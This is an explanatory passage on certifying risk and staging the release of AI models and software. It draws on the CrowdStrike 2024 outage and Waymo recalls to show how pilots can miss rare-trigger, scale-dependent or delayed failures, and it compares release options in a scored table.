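For standard Learn-then-Test, the gap was 3.0 points. A small gap means the method certifies nearly every policy that meets the limit, including the riskier ones. This gives a developer more choice but doesn't make the chosen policy safer. In one of the 49 combinations, the adaptive version certified an overly risky policy 11.7% of the time, slightly more often than allowed.

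Most of the improvement comes from certifying a different quantity. Existing methods that adjust for dependence but still certify the fixed risk had the same gap of 3.0 points as the standard method. The new quantity describes the period the developer observed, not the future. In the example with unusual weeks, StreamLTT could correctly certify a model after a long run of ordinary weeks, and the model could still fail widely the next week. The experiments also used limits of 5% and 10%, far above the failure rates that matter for a rare disaster.

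### When the pilot doesn't trigger the flaw

An update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows that a record of successful releases can prove very little. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company had introduced a new type of detection rule that February. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program that used the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as a rule accepted any value for the 21st input, and all the rules in the company's tests and in several successful releases to customers did.

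On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update with a rule that checked the 21st input, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows computers that received it tried to read a value that didn't exist, and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The withdrawal stopped new crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's own analysis gives no count of devices, but it reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

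None of the earlier successful releases had tested the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about this flaw. Piloting the July update itself on a few dozen machines would probably have revealed the problem, because the update crashed computers soon after they received it. CrowdStrike now releases every such update in stages to successively wider groups of customers, with time to observe the effects between stages.

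Self-driving cars have the same difficulty with conditions that rarely occur. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its whole fleet that day and later recalled all 3,791 cars, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The report estimates that 100% of them had the defect. The company had data from over 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026), but miles on dry roads provide little evidence about how the cars handle floods.

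Waymo's response was close to an ideal staged release, since it restricted every car within hours of one incident without passengers. It could do this because it owns all the cars and controls where they drive.

Finding a lasting fix for another defect was harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars, again all defective, that could drive into construction zones on freeways. It lists one incident on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix in April, and between cones near San Francisco in May. Thirteen incidents on three days suggest the cars were reacting in the same way to the same roadworks, so they provide evidence about far fewer than thirteen independent situations.

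Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 cars. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy.

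A fix is also a new release to the whole fleet, and it can introduce new flaws or leave part of the old one in place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Most of the violations that NHTSA later reviewed happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

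A small release of an AI model can miss failures that only occur when the release is large. Few people will search for a jailbreak in a model with 300 users, and trading systems that all make the same choice can't move a market while there are only a few of them.

### Late harm and intolerable harm

A pilot also misses harm that appears after it ends. If only a tenth of failures are visible by then, a flawed model has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 deployments without a visible failure. The chance of a flaw after a clean pilot is 7.6%, only slightly lower than the original 10%. If half of the failures are visible, it is 2.4%. When attackers could take a year to find a security hole in code, waiting longer between stages may help more than adding customers to the pilot.

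Staging also can't help if a single failure is intolerable. In the original example, the chance of at least one failure is 10% whether the developer releases everything at once or starts with a pilot, because the pilot reveals a flaw only when the flaw causes a failure. Staging reduces only the number of failures that follow.

### Release now, in stages or later

We can see how these cases change the choice if we score each option by its expected loss plus its 95% CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

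Suppose again that the model has a 10% chance of a flaw, and that fully releasing a flawed model counts as 1,000 failures. Each month without the model harms customers as much as 10 failures. The pilot takes a month and ends at the first failure, after which a repair takes six months. Alternatively, the developer can test the model for six more months and then release it to everyone. These tests catch the flaw 80% of the time, even if its trigger is rare, and repairing it then also takes six months.

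| Score (lower is better) | Pilot can trigger the flaw | Pilot can't trigger the flaw | One failure is as bad as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Pilot, then release | 184 | 1,120 | 1,186 |
| Test for six months, then release | 581 | 581 | 581 |
| Test, then pilot, then release | 226 | 601 | 625 |

When the pilot can trigger the flaw, staging is the best option, with an expected loss of 21 and a CVaR of 163, compared with 85 and 496 for testing alone. In the other two columns, staging is even worse than releasing the model to everyone now, because the developer waits a month and gains nothing useful.

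A developer usually won't know which column applies. If one failure is tolerable, the pilot scores better than testing alone when the chance that the pilot can't trigger the flaw is below about 21%. After the CrowdStrike and Waymo cases, a developer would need good evidence to put that chance so low for a new kind of system. Doing both is never the best option in the table, but its score is within 45 points of the best in every column, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who can't tell how a flaw would appear.
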